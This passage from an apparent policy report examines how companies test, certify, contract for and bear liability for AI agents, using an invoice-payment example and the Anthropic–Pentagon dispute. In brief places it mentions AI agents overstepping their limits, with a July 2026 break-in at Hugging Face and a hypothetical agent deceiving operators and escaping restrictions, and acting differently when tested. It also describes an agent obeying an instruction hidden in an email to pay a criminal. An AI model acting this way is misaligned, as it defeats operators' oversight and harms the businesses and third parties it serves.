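If the buyer sets the threshold after seeing the results, it will be tempted to accept whatever it got. The vendor in the invoice example claims one error per 10,000 invoices. An agent with three per 10,000 would cost the company an extra $200,000 a year, so the company wants a test that tells the two apart. If errors are independent, the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the expected number is m is approximately:

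P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

The table applies this formula to three possible rules.

| Rule for passing | Chance that an agent with 1 error per 10,000 passes | Chance that an agent with 3 errors per 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 5,000 invoices | 61% | 22% |
| No errors in 30,000 invoices | 5% | 0.01% |
| At most 8 errors in 50,000 invoices | 93% | 4% |

A rule that allows no errors in 30,000 invoices would reject the good agent 95% of the time. The rule that allows eight errors works much better. At 50 cents an invoice, the test costs $25,000, and people also have to spend time checking the results.

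Some failures should end the trial the first time they happen, such as the agent paying an account number it found only in an email. No affordable trial will measure the 1% yearly chance of a severe failure, so the company has to manage that risk by limiting what the agent can do. It should also compare the first months of live use with the trial, because Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that models may notice when they are being tested.

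### Keep some rights after signing

The test result applies to one version of the agent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. On the Pentagon's systems, the old model stays in place until the Pentagon approves a successor. Customers of an online service often have no such control, so they need notice of a model change and enough time to repeat their tests before they lose the old version. If a contract lets the vendor "improve the service at any time", the results of the $25,000 trial no longer apply after the first change to the model.

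Buyers also need the vendor to tell them about incidents, including those at other customers that use the same version. A good notice clause sets a deadline in hours and covers unauthorised actions even if no money was lost. Many existing clauses cover only breaches of personal data, so they may not apply when an agent pays the wrong supplier. The buyer also needs logs of what the agent did, what it had permission to do and who approved each exception, because an annual copy of a certificate is a poor substitute for auditing the agent.

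Finally, a buyer should be able to leave the vendor by revoking the agent's access the same day, taking its data with it and carrying on working. This depends partly on the buyer, because a company that has dismissed all its invoice clerks can't easily switch off the agent that replaced them, whatever the contract allows. Even the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Small buyers rarely have the staff for all this or the bargaining power to change a vendor's standard terms, including the liability cap. Many will rely on a certificate.

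### What certificates prove

A certificate shows that an auditor checked specific things against a written standard on a particular date. How well it identifies safer vendors depends on how hard it is for less safe vendors to get. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe against independent safety ratings. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from it.

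A company can have its management system for AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate is useful evidence about a vendor that will have to handle incidents for years, but the auditor doesn't test how the product behaves. A vendor could hold the certificate and sell an agent that gets one payment in a hundred wrong, as long as the vendor had assessed that risk and was managing it by its own procedures.

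AIUC-1 is an attempt to certify the agent itself. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), founded by Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the evaluation group METR. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports that AIUC consulted about 250 security and risk managers and has raised roughly €47 million. According to *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* (Stan, 2026), the standard has 51 requirements. They cover things like how the agent stores passwords, whether it runs code in an isolated environment, and when a human oversees it. For each requirement, the vendor needs a written policy, a technical implementation and an operating process. Outside testers also attack the agent every quarter.

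In the technical part, the agent faces about 5,000 test scenarios. Some test whether it can be persuaded to ignore its restrictions, while others test whether it invents facts or leaks confidential data. TecnoAndroid reports that AI systems run and analyse the tests and that people make the final check. The British standards body BSI offers the audit of policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

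The testers choose situations in which agents tend to go wrong, so the 5,000 scenarios don't yield a failure rate that a buyer could put into a budget. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of ordinary invoices and the agent passed them all, the company could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 6 in 10,000, which still allows $600,000 of errors a year. The results are better suited to comparing agents, and insurers can use them to set premiums. Vendors can change a model between quarterly tests, so a buyer should ask which version and which tools the latest round covered.

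In August 2026 Lovable, whose platform builds software from a customer's description, became the first coding agent platform to hold the certificate. Stan reports that about 80% of the people who build on Lovable are non-technical. These customers can't inspect the code they receive, so they gain the most from someone else's inspection. They are also the least able to judge its scope, such as whether it covers flaws in their applications or only the agent's behaviour.

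According to Stan, the certificate comes with insurance through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, which covers customers of a certified agent against the failures that the standard is meant to prevent. But AIUC wrote the standard, certifies against it and arranges the insurance, so it earns more when more vendors pass. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, cautions that AIUC-1 is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

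AIUC replies that insurance improves the tester's incentives. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, the summary of a podcast interview with Dattani, describes the tester as having "skin in the game". An ordinary auditor gets its fee whether or not the product later fails, while an insurer that certifies bad agents pays claims. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and its safety mark is still on household appliances.

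The reply is convincing for common losses but much less so for rare ones. With 20 certified vendors, each with a 1% yearly chance of a severe failure, there is about a 37% chance of no severe failures in five years. In that case, a standard that did nothing about severe failures would still look fine. It also matters whose money is at stake. If insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims and AIUC earns fees, then AIUC mainly risks its reputation and its relationship with those insurers. A buyer can at least ask who pays, up to what limit and with what exclusions.

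Vendors pay for certificates partly to sell faster. According to Zeno.FM's summary, the 100-page audit report replaces about 70% of the back-and-forth over vendor questionnaires. A vendor saves that time even if its agent is no safer than before, so vendors' paying for certificates doesn't show how much their customers value safety.

### How much buyers will pay

The more accurate agent would save the invoice company $200,000 a year, or $1 an invoice, which is twice what the agent costs to run. A rational buyer that could tell the two agents apart would pay up to $1 more per invoice for the more accurate one.

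There is little direct evidence of what companies actually pay. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors, and another in which over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI risk. These answers show worry but not willingness to pay, since respondents could say they wanted insurance without having to buy it.

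Researchers can get closer with a choice experiment. Participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features and in price, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature and each dollar affects their choices. Then:

willingness to pay for a feature = effect of the feature ÷ effect of one dollar on the price

If a safety feature raises a product's appeal by 0.6 points and each extra dollar a month lowers it by 0.2, people will pay about $3 a month for the feature. König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) applied this method to choices between personal AI assistants made by more than 1,000 people in Germany. The title gives the main result: *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*. Being able to see why an assistant recommends something is related to safety, but it is not the same as a lower chance of disaster. The choices were also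 hypothetical.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to state truthfully how much they valued internet-connected household devices. Participants would pay significantly more for devices whose labels described better security and privacy practices. The premium varied by practice, and they valued multi-factor authentication (a second login step) least, mainly because they found it a nuisance.

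That detail probably carries over to AI agents, since many safeguards slow the user down or make the agent refuse a request. Buyers may pay for protections they never notice but value a product less when its protections get in their way. But neither experiment involved a purchasing department, and companies can calculate their losses in a way that a person choosing a smart speaker can't. A similar experiment with corporate buyers would have to vary the agent's error rate, the evidence for that rate and the price separately.

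### What governments write into their contracts

Governments publish many of their purchasing terms. In the United States, the main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies spend and operate. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For such uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop a use that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

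A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor performance, avoid dependence on one vendor, and learn of new AI features before the vendor adds them. Vendors may not train commercial models on the government's non-public data without explicit consent.

OMB issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI". Contracts for language models must now require the models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies must also collect documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a model or system card. Under the executive order, the vendor pays to decommission the system if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

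The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, published a draft AI clause for comment in March 2026. The clause would have required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours and barred them from training on government data. It would also have let the government use the AI for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's usage policies.

The European Union has voluntary model clauses, last revised in March 2025, that public bodies can attach to their contracts for buying AI. The full version, for high-risk systems, follows the EU's AI Act and makes the supplier responsible for risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also gives the buyer a right to audit and requires the supplier to help the buyer explain the system's decisions to the people they affect. A lighter version covers other systems.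 Neither version covers payment or liability, which the parties have to negotiate separately.

The EU clauses and the GSA draft both give the buyer more information. They differ in what happens when a supplier wants to restrict a use to protect third parties. That question had already reached the courts in the United States.

### The Pentagon penalises a seller's limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce these limits technically.

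In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree.

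Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

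Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair process. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that this did not describe Anthropic. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

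The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. This statute covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualifies. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought they made no difference.

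The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that this reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson makes a similar point about any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith.

The Pentagon had a legitimate concern as a buyer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. The invoice company would have the same concern about an agent that might refuse to pay certain suppliers at the end of the quarter. Anthropic defended its restrictions partly on quality grounds, saying Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. But a ban on mass surveillance mainly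 protects people who aren't party to the sale. The buyer gives up options and gets little in return, so it has no commercial reason to pay more and some reason to pay less.

No one disputes that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else, in which case Anthropic's limits would have cost it a $200 million agreement. Anthropic estimated that the wider measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic made the estimate in a lawsuit in which a large number helped its case, although the government submitted nothing to rebut it. The appeals court was more sceptical, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. That doesn't show that the measures were harmless, because Judge Lin had suspended many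 of them within a month.

The courts disagree about what the Pentagon was punishing. If Judge Lin is right, another vendor that kept the same limits but stayed quiet about them would probably lose only the contract. If the appeals court is right, a vendor could be excluded for the limits alone, and the exclusion would also cover its sales to defence contractors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

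The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. The National Law Review notes that the relevant contract clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", and that it's unclear whether this includes a contractor's accounting software. A defence contractor whose invoice agent runs on Claude might replace it as a precaution, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

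## Who pays for harm under contracts and product liability law

A buyer can test an AI agent thoroughly and still lose money when it fails. The buyer's contract with the vendor mainly determines how much of that loss the vendor must repay. People who didn't sign the contract have to rely on negligence and product liability law, which courts have only begun to apply to AI.

### What the standard terms promise

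Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent or its product was defective. The terms also exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", without a warranty (a contractual promise about quality), and leaves the customer to judge whether a person should review the output. Anthropic is also not liable for disruption caused by suspending the service.

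OpenAI used the same 12-month cap in its services agreement of May 2025, but lifted it for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), an entry in a database of companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions from a newer agreement dated January 2026. Anthropic's terms have no such exceptions, but California law governs them for most customers outside Europe and doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI also promised that its services would work materially as their documentation describes. That promise helps a buyer only if the documentation is specific, for example about how often an agent makes mistakes.

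Google Cloud's general cap on liability is the greater of 12 months' fees and $500, according to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. For preview products, it offers no indemnity and in most cases pays at most $25,000. Microsoft's standard customer agreement also caps liability for subscriptions at 12 months' fees. Caps like these were common in software contracts long before AI agents, when a typical failure was a few hours without service.

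Newer clauses on agents put more of the responsibility on the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers are responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including making payments. They must set suitable limits, supervise the agent in proportion to the risk, and report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. Under these terms, a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier would have trouble arguing that OpenAI was responsible.

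Developers are more generous about copyright. If a publisher sues a paying customer over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic promises to defend the customer and pay the judgment, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply. The indemnity extends to claims about Anthropic's training data. But it leaves out claims that arise from:

- the customer's own inputs, or changes the customer made to the output
- combining the output with another company's technology or content
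- using a patented invention that appears in the output
- using the output in trade in a way that infringes a trademark
- uses that the customer knew, or should have known, would infringe someone's rights

OpenAI's indemnity has similar gaps. It also doesn't apply if the customer ignored or switched off a relevant safety or citation feature, and it doesn't cover beta services. Google Cloud publishes a list of the services its AI indemnity covers, and for its main models the list includes only the generally available versions. Microsoft's copyright commitment depends on customers keeping its content filters on.

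These indemnities wouldn't help the invoice company, because paying a supplier twice isn't copyright infringement. They don't cover defamation or physical injury either. Covering copyright but not these other harms makes some sense, since a developer chooses its training data but has little control over which bank accounts a customer connects to an agent.

Customers may also have to indemnify AI developers. In the May 2025 agreement, customers promised to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sued over an application they had built on its models, and the liability cap didn't apply to that promise. A small vendor could therefore owe OpenAI far more for a failure than OpenAI could owe the vendor. Anthropic asks less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they put in and about uses that break its rules.

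Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Arbitration is usually confidential, so other buyers learn little about how these clauses work when an AI agent causes a large loss.

### What a cap of 12 months' fees is worth

The invoice company pays its vendor $100,000 a year. If the agent causes the $10 million failure and the contract caps liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, the vendor owes at most $100,000, or 1% of the loss. If the failure comes two months into the contract, the company has paid only about $16,700, so the cap is about 0.17% of the loss.

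The company might not even get that. It would first have to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is hard if the vendor sold the agent "as is". It would then have to show that the $10 million was a direct loss. The vendor could argue that the direct loss is the value of a service that didn't work, and that the money that went to the wrong accounts is an indirect loss.

The cap also leaves the vendor with very little incentive under the contract to prevent the failure. If a severe failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, it costs an average of $100,000 a year, of which the vendor pays at most $1,000. The vendor might still spend more than that on prevention, because it would lose other customers after a public disaster.

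A buyer can try to negotiate a higher cap. The table shows how much this would add to the vendor's expected annual payout, compared with the $100,000 cap, if the vendor paid for severe failures up to the new limit.

| New cap | Extra expected cost per year | Per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $9,000 | 4.5 cents |
| $5 million | $49,000 | 24.5 cents |
| $10 million | $99,000 | 49.5 cents |

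The agent costs 50 cents an invoice, so full cover would roughly double the price, before any charge for the vendor's uncertainty. If the chance of failure is really 5%, full cover would cost about $2.48 an invoice. The company could afford either amount, because using the agent saves it $5.50 an invoice. A vendor that refuses to quote any price for a higher liability cap may not know its failure rate.

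Vendors have a reasonable argument against covering every loss. The buyer decides which accounts the agent can reach and whether a person approves large payments, so a vendor that covered everything would face the same moral hazard as an insurer. A better contract would assign the losses from each kind of failure to whichever party can prevent it more cheaply. The vendor might accept liability of up to $5 million for losses from a faulty update, while the buyer bears the losses from permissions it should not have granted.

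The vendor's contract with the developer of the underlying model may also cap how much the vendor can recover. Suppose the vendor pays the developer $20,000 of the company's $100,000. Under a 12-month cap, the vendor can recover at most $20,000 from the developer for a failure that affects the company, regardless of what it has promised the company.

### Negligence and strict liability

A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. If the agent deletes a database belonging to someone outside the contract, that person can sue for the whole loss but must find a legal ground for the claim.

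The usual ground is negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would. Judge Learned Hand gave it a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. A precaution is required if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P is how much it lowers the probability.

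Suppose that an agent has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 million of damage to outsiders, and that a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.5% × $10 million, or $50,000, which is more than it costs, so a company that goes without it is negligent. But if the true chance is 0.2%, the safeguard prevents only $10,000 of expected loss and the company may skip it. The break-even point is 0.4%. A record with no incidents wouldn't settle which rate is right, so honest experts on opposite sides of a trial could disagree about whether the company was careless.

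Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly. They often look at what other companies do, so published standards matter even when they are voluntary.

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm without proof of carelessness. In this example, a careful company under a negligence rule pays $20,000 a year for the safeguard and nothing for the accidents that still happen, so outsiders bear that $50,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability, the company pays for both, a total of $70,000 a year. The company has the same reason to buy the safeguard under either rule, but only strict liability includes the whole cost of the harm in the agent's price. If the agent earns the company $60,000 a year before these costs, the company would stop using it under strict liability but not under negligence.

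US courts also generally don't allow negligence or product claims by victims who lose only money, a restriction called the economic loss rule. The invoice company could probably claim only under its contract, which caps what it can recover. The rule has exceptions for certain wrongs, such as defamation and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it), and some early AI cases rely on these exceptions.

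### What makes a product defective

American law treats a product as defective in three situations. The first is when the item differs from its design, like a kettle that left the factory with a loose wire. In that case, the maker pays no matter how careful it was. The second is when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third is when the maker failed to give a reasonable warning.

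The test for a design is close to Hand's formula, because the court weighs the cost of the alternative design against the harm it would have prevented. Liability in design cases is therefore often not very strict, even though lawyers call it strict liability. California law is more favorable to victims, who can argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. And once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

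Failure to warn is an attractive claim for victims because a warning costs almost nothing. Developers already warn users that answers may be wrong. This general notice is weak protection if the developer knew about a specific danger, and it doesn't excuse a design that the developer could have made safer cheaply.

### Europe's new product liability directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

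A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, how it interacts with other products, whether it can keep learning after the sale, and whether it meets safety rules, including those on cybersecurity. The victim doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. A product isn't defective merely because a better one comes out later, which matters in an industry that replaces its models every few months.

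The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
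3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. It generally can't defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own software update or a missing security update. It can't limit its liability to victims by contract, so a 12-month cap doesn't protect it from these claims.

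However, the invoice company couldn't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. A company would have no claim even if an agent emptied its bank account. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, and property and data used exclusively for work don't count. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, its maker may have to compensate them.

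Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, its courts will generally have to keep applying the old national law in disputes between private parties, reading it in line with the directive as far as they can. Victims in different countries could therefore have different rights over the same product for a while. The Commission had planned a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

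### The early cases

Trout and colleagues think the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. In the refund case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether a person or a chatbot produced it. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but few companies have tried the argument since.

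*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of product liability for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a character on the company's app, died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, and held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the design was defective.

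*Raine v. OpenAI* involves similar claims in California, where the law on design defects is more favourable to victims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, say that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It blamed misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the system had repeatedly directed Adam to seek help. If a court accepts the argument about misuse, terms that forbid dangerous uses could protect a developer even when it knows that many users ignore them.

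In *Wolf River v. Google*, the victim had no dealings with the AI system. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued in 2025 because Google's AI summaries had shown people the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says that customers cancelled contracts, and it wants at least $110 million. Suing for defamation avoids the economic loss rule, but the company has to show that Google was at fault. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 against a radio host after ChatGPT had generated a false accusation of embezzlement against him. The only person who saw the accusation had not believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Wolf River has a stronger case on the first point if its customers believed the summaries.

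US senators have proposed bills that would expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. It would also stop developers from using contracts to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. The bill could improve disclosure, but it would leave professionals or their clients with losses that the developer might have prevented.

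### Is there a safer design?

A safer alternative design for a car might be a stronger fuel tank. The alternatives for a trained model might include different training data, further training, an output filter, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Filters and approval rules are the easiest to argue about in court because they have a known cost and don't require retraining the model.

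The invoice agent shows how the argument could go. An agent with three errors per 10,000 invoices costs its user $1 more per invoice in errors than one with a single error. If the vendor could have got the lower rate by spending 20 cents an invoice on a second check, leaving out the check looks unreasonable. If the check costs $1.50, it doesn't. (The economic loss rule might block this particular claim, but the reasoning is the same when the errors injure people.)

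A change to a model can also make it worse at something else. A filter that blocks every payment to a new account would stop a lot of fraud but also prevent the company from paying new suppliers. The court has to consider the design's effects on all users, including people who would suffer if the system refused legitimate requests, even though the victim's lawyer will concentrate on the one case that went wrong.

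Experts can run the same invoice through the agent 10,000 times with the safeguard and 10,000 times without it, which nobody can do with a car crash. But this only works if the developer has kept the old model and the settings in use that day, so a court's power to order disclosure matters more in AI cases than in most others.

It's also unclear whether a single wrong output could count as a manufacturing defect. Every copy of a model is identical, so no copy has a flaw that the others lack. But a victim could argue that the developer designed the system to make correct payments, and that a wrong payment departs from that design. If courts accepted this argument, developers would pay for every harmful error, however rare it was and however careful they had been, and could price errors much as a kettle maker prices faulty kettles. Courts seem more likely to treat errors as a question of design,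 in which case one error in 10,000 may be acceptable.

### Several companies behind one loss

Suppose the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email and pays a criminal. Any of three parties could have prevented the payment: the developer by training the model to resist such instructions, the vendor by keeping emails separate from payment commands, or the deployer by requiring approval for payments.

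American law usually holds the maker of a component liable if the component was defective or if the maker substantially helped to fit it into the final product. The judge in *Garcia* let the claims against Google proceed partly because the plaintiff alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the app. Developers that work closely with a vendor may therefore take on more liability than those that only sell access. That would discourage close work even if it makes products safer.

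The EU directive lets a victim claim the full amount from any company liable for the damage, including the maker of a defective component, and leaves the companies to divide it afterwards. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the modified product, but it isn't clear how much modification that takes. For example, a page of instructions for a general model is quick to write but can completely change what the model does.

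Some US states limit each company's liability to its own share of the fault. If a jury in one of those states finds the developer 20% responsible for a $10 million loss, the vendor 30% and the deployer 50%, and the vendor has no money, the victim cannot recover the vendor's $3 million. In other states the victim can collect it from the developer or the deployer. A developer with tens of billions of dollars will be the obvious company to sue there, even when its share of the fault is small.

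### Actions nobody intended

Product liability doesn't depend on intention. The maker of a brake that fails because of a defective design pays for the harm, even though it never intended the failure. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, for example that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

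Some developers will find it difficult to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. A risk warning like those in Anthropic's prospectus protects the company against claims by its shareholders, but it could help an injured outsider show that the company knew of the danger. Still, a developer can foresee that an AI agent will sometimes exceed its authority without foreseeing how, and courts differ on how specific that foresight must be.

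A more basic problem with applying product law to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is that OpenAI was testing its agents and had not sold them to anyone for that purpose. Product liability generally applies to goods that a company has put on the market, so a developer can cause serious harm with a system before those rules apply. A victim of an internal test would probably have to prove negligence, for example in how the developer isolated the test environment.

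### Companies that cannot pay

All of these rules assume that the company found liable can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company takes too little care when it doesn't have enough money to cover the harm it might cause. It can't lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger loss as if it were equal to its assets.

The $20,000 safeguard, for example, cuts the chance of $10 million in harm from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it saves the company, on average, 0.5% of whatever it would have to pay for the accident. Under negligence it saves the full 1%, because a company that takes care pays nothing even if the accident happens. This assumes that a careless company pays for the whole accident.

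| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $3 million | $15,000 | $30,000 | Only under negligence |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

Strict liability makes a product's price reflect more of the harm it causes, but it requires companies to have more money to pay damages. This is a problem for AI agents because a small startup with little money can sell an agent to hundreds of businesses. An uncapped indemnity from such a startup is worth no more than the startup's assets. A large company can also put a risky product into a subsidiary that owns very little, although courts sometimes make the parent pay.

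Governments can respond by requiring companies to hold enough capital or insurance to pay for the harm they might cause, as most already do with drivers. Neither requirement works for a loss larger than any company or insurer could pay. Even Anthropic couldn't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so Shavell's argument applies to it as it does to the startup.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the co-authors of the insurance paper by Trout and colleagues, has proposed a way round this. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he points out that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills the victims or bankrupts the developer. He would therefore make developers pay in advance, through smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. Courts would add punitive damages, which go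 beyond compensation, to reflect the risk the developer had taken with everyone else. In simplified form:

punitive damages per accident = expected harm that nobody could collect ÷ expected number of such accidents

Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The other $900 billion would go unpaid, so the expected unpaid harm is $900 million. If a smaller accident that reveals the same danger has a 10% chance of happening, the punitive damages for that accident should be $900 million ÷ 0.1, or $9 billion. Before the release, the developer would then expect to pay for the whole risk and would have reason to spend accordingly on preventing it.

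Weil would concentrate the damages on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. They would apply if an agent deceived its operators and escaped its restrictions to complete a small fraud, but not if it made an ordinary arithmetic error. He also argues that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

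The proposal rightly gives a developer a financial reason to care about losses it could never pay. Its main weakness is that the damages depend on the probability of catastrophe, which courts have no reliable way to estimate. Changing that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the damages from $9 billion to $90 million. Weil could fairly reply that current law effectively sets the figure at zero, which is probably also wrong. But a developer can't plan around an award that might vary a hundredfold with the choice of expert.

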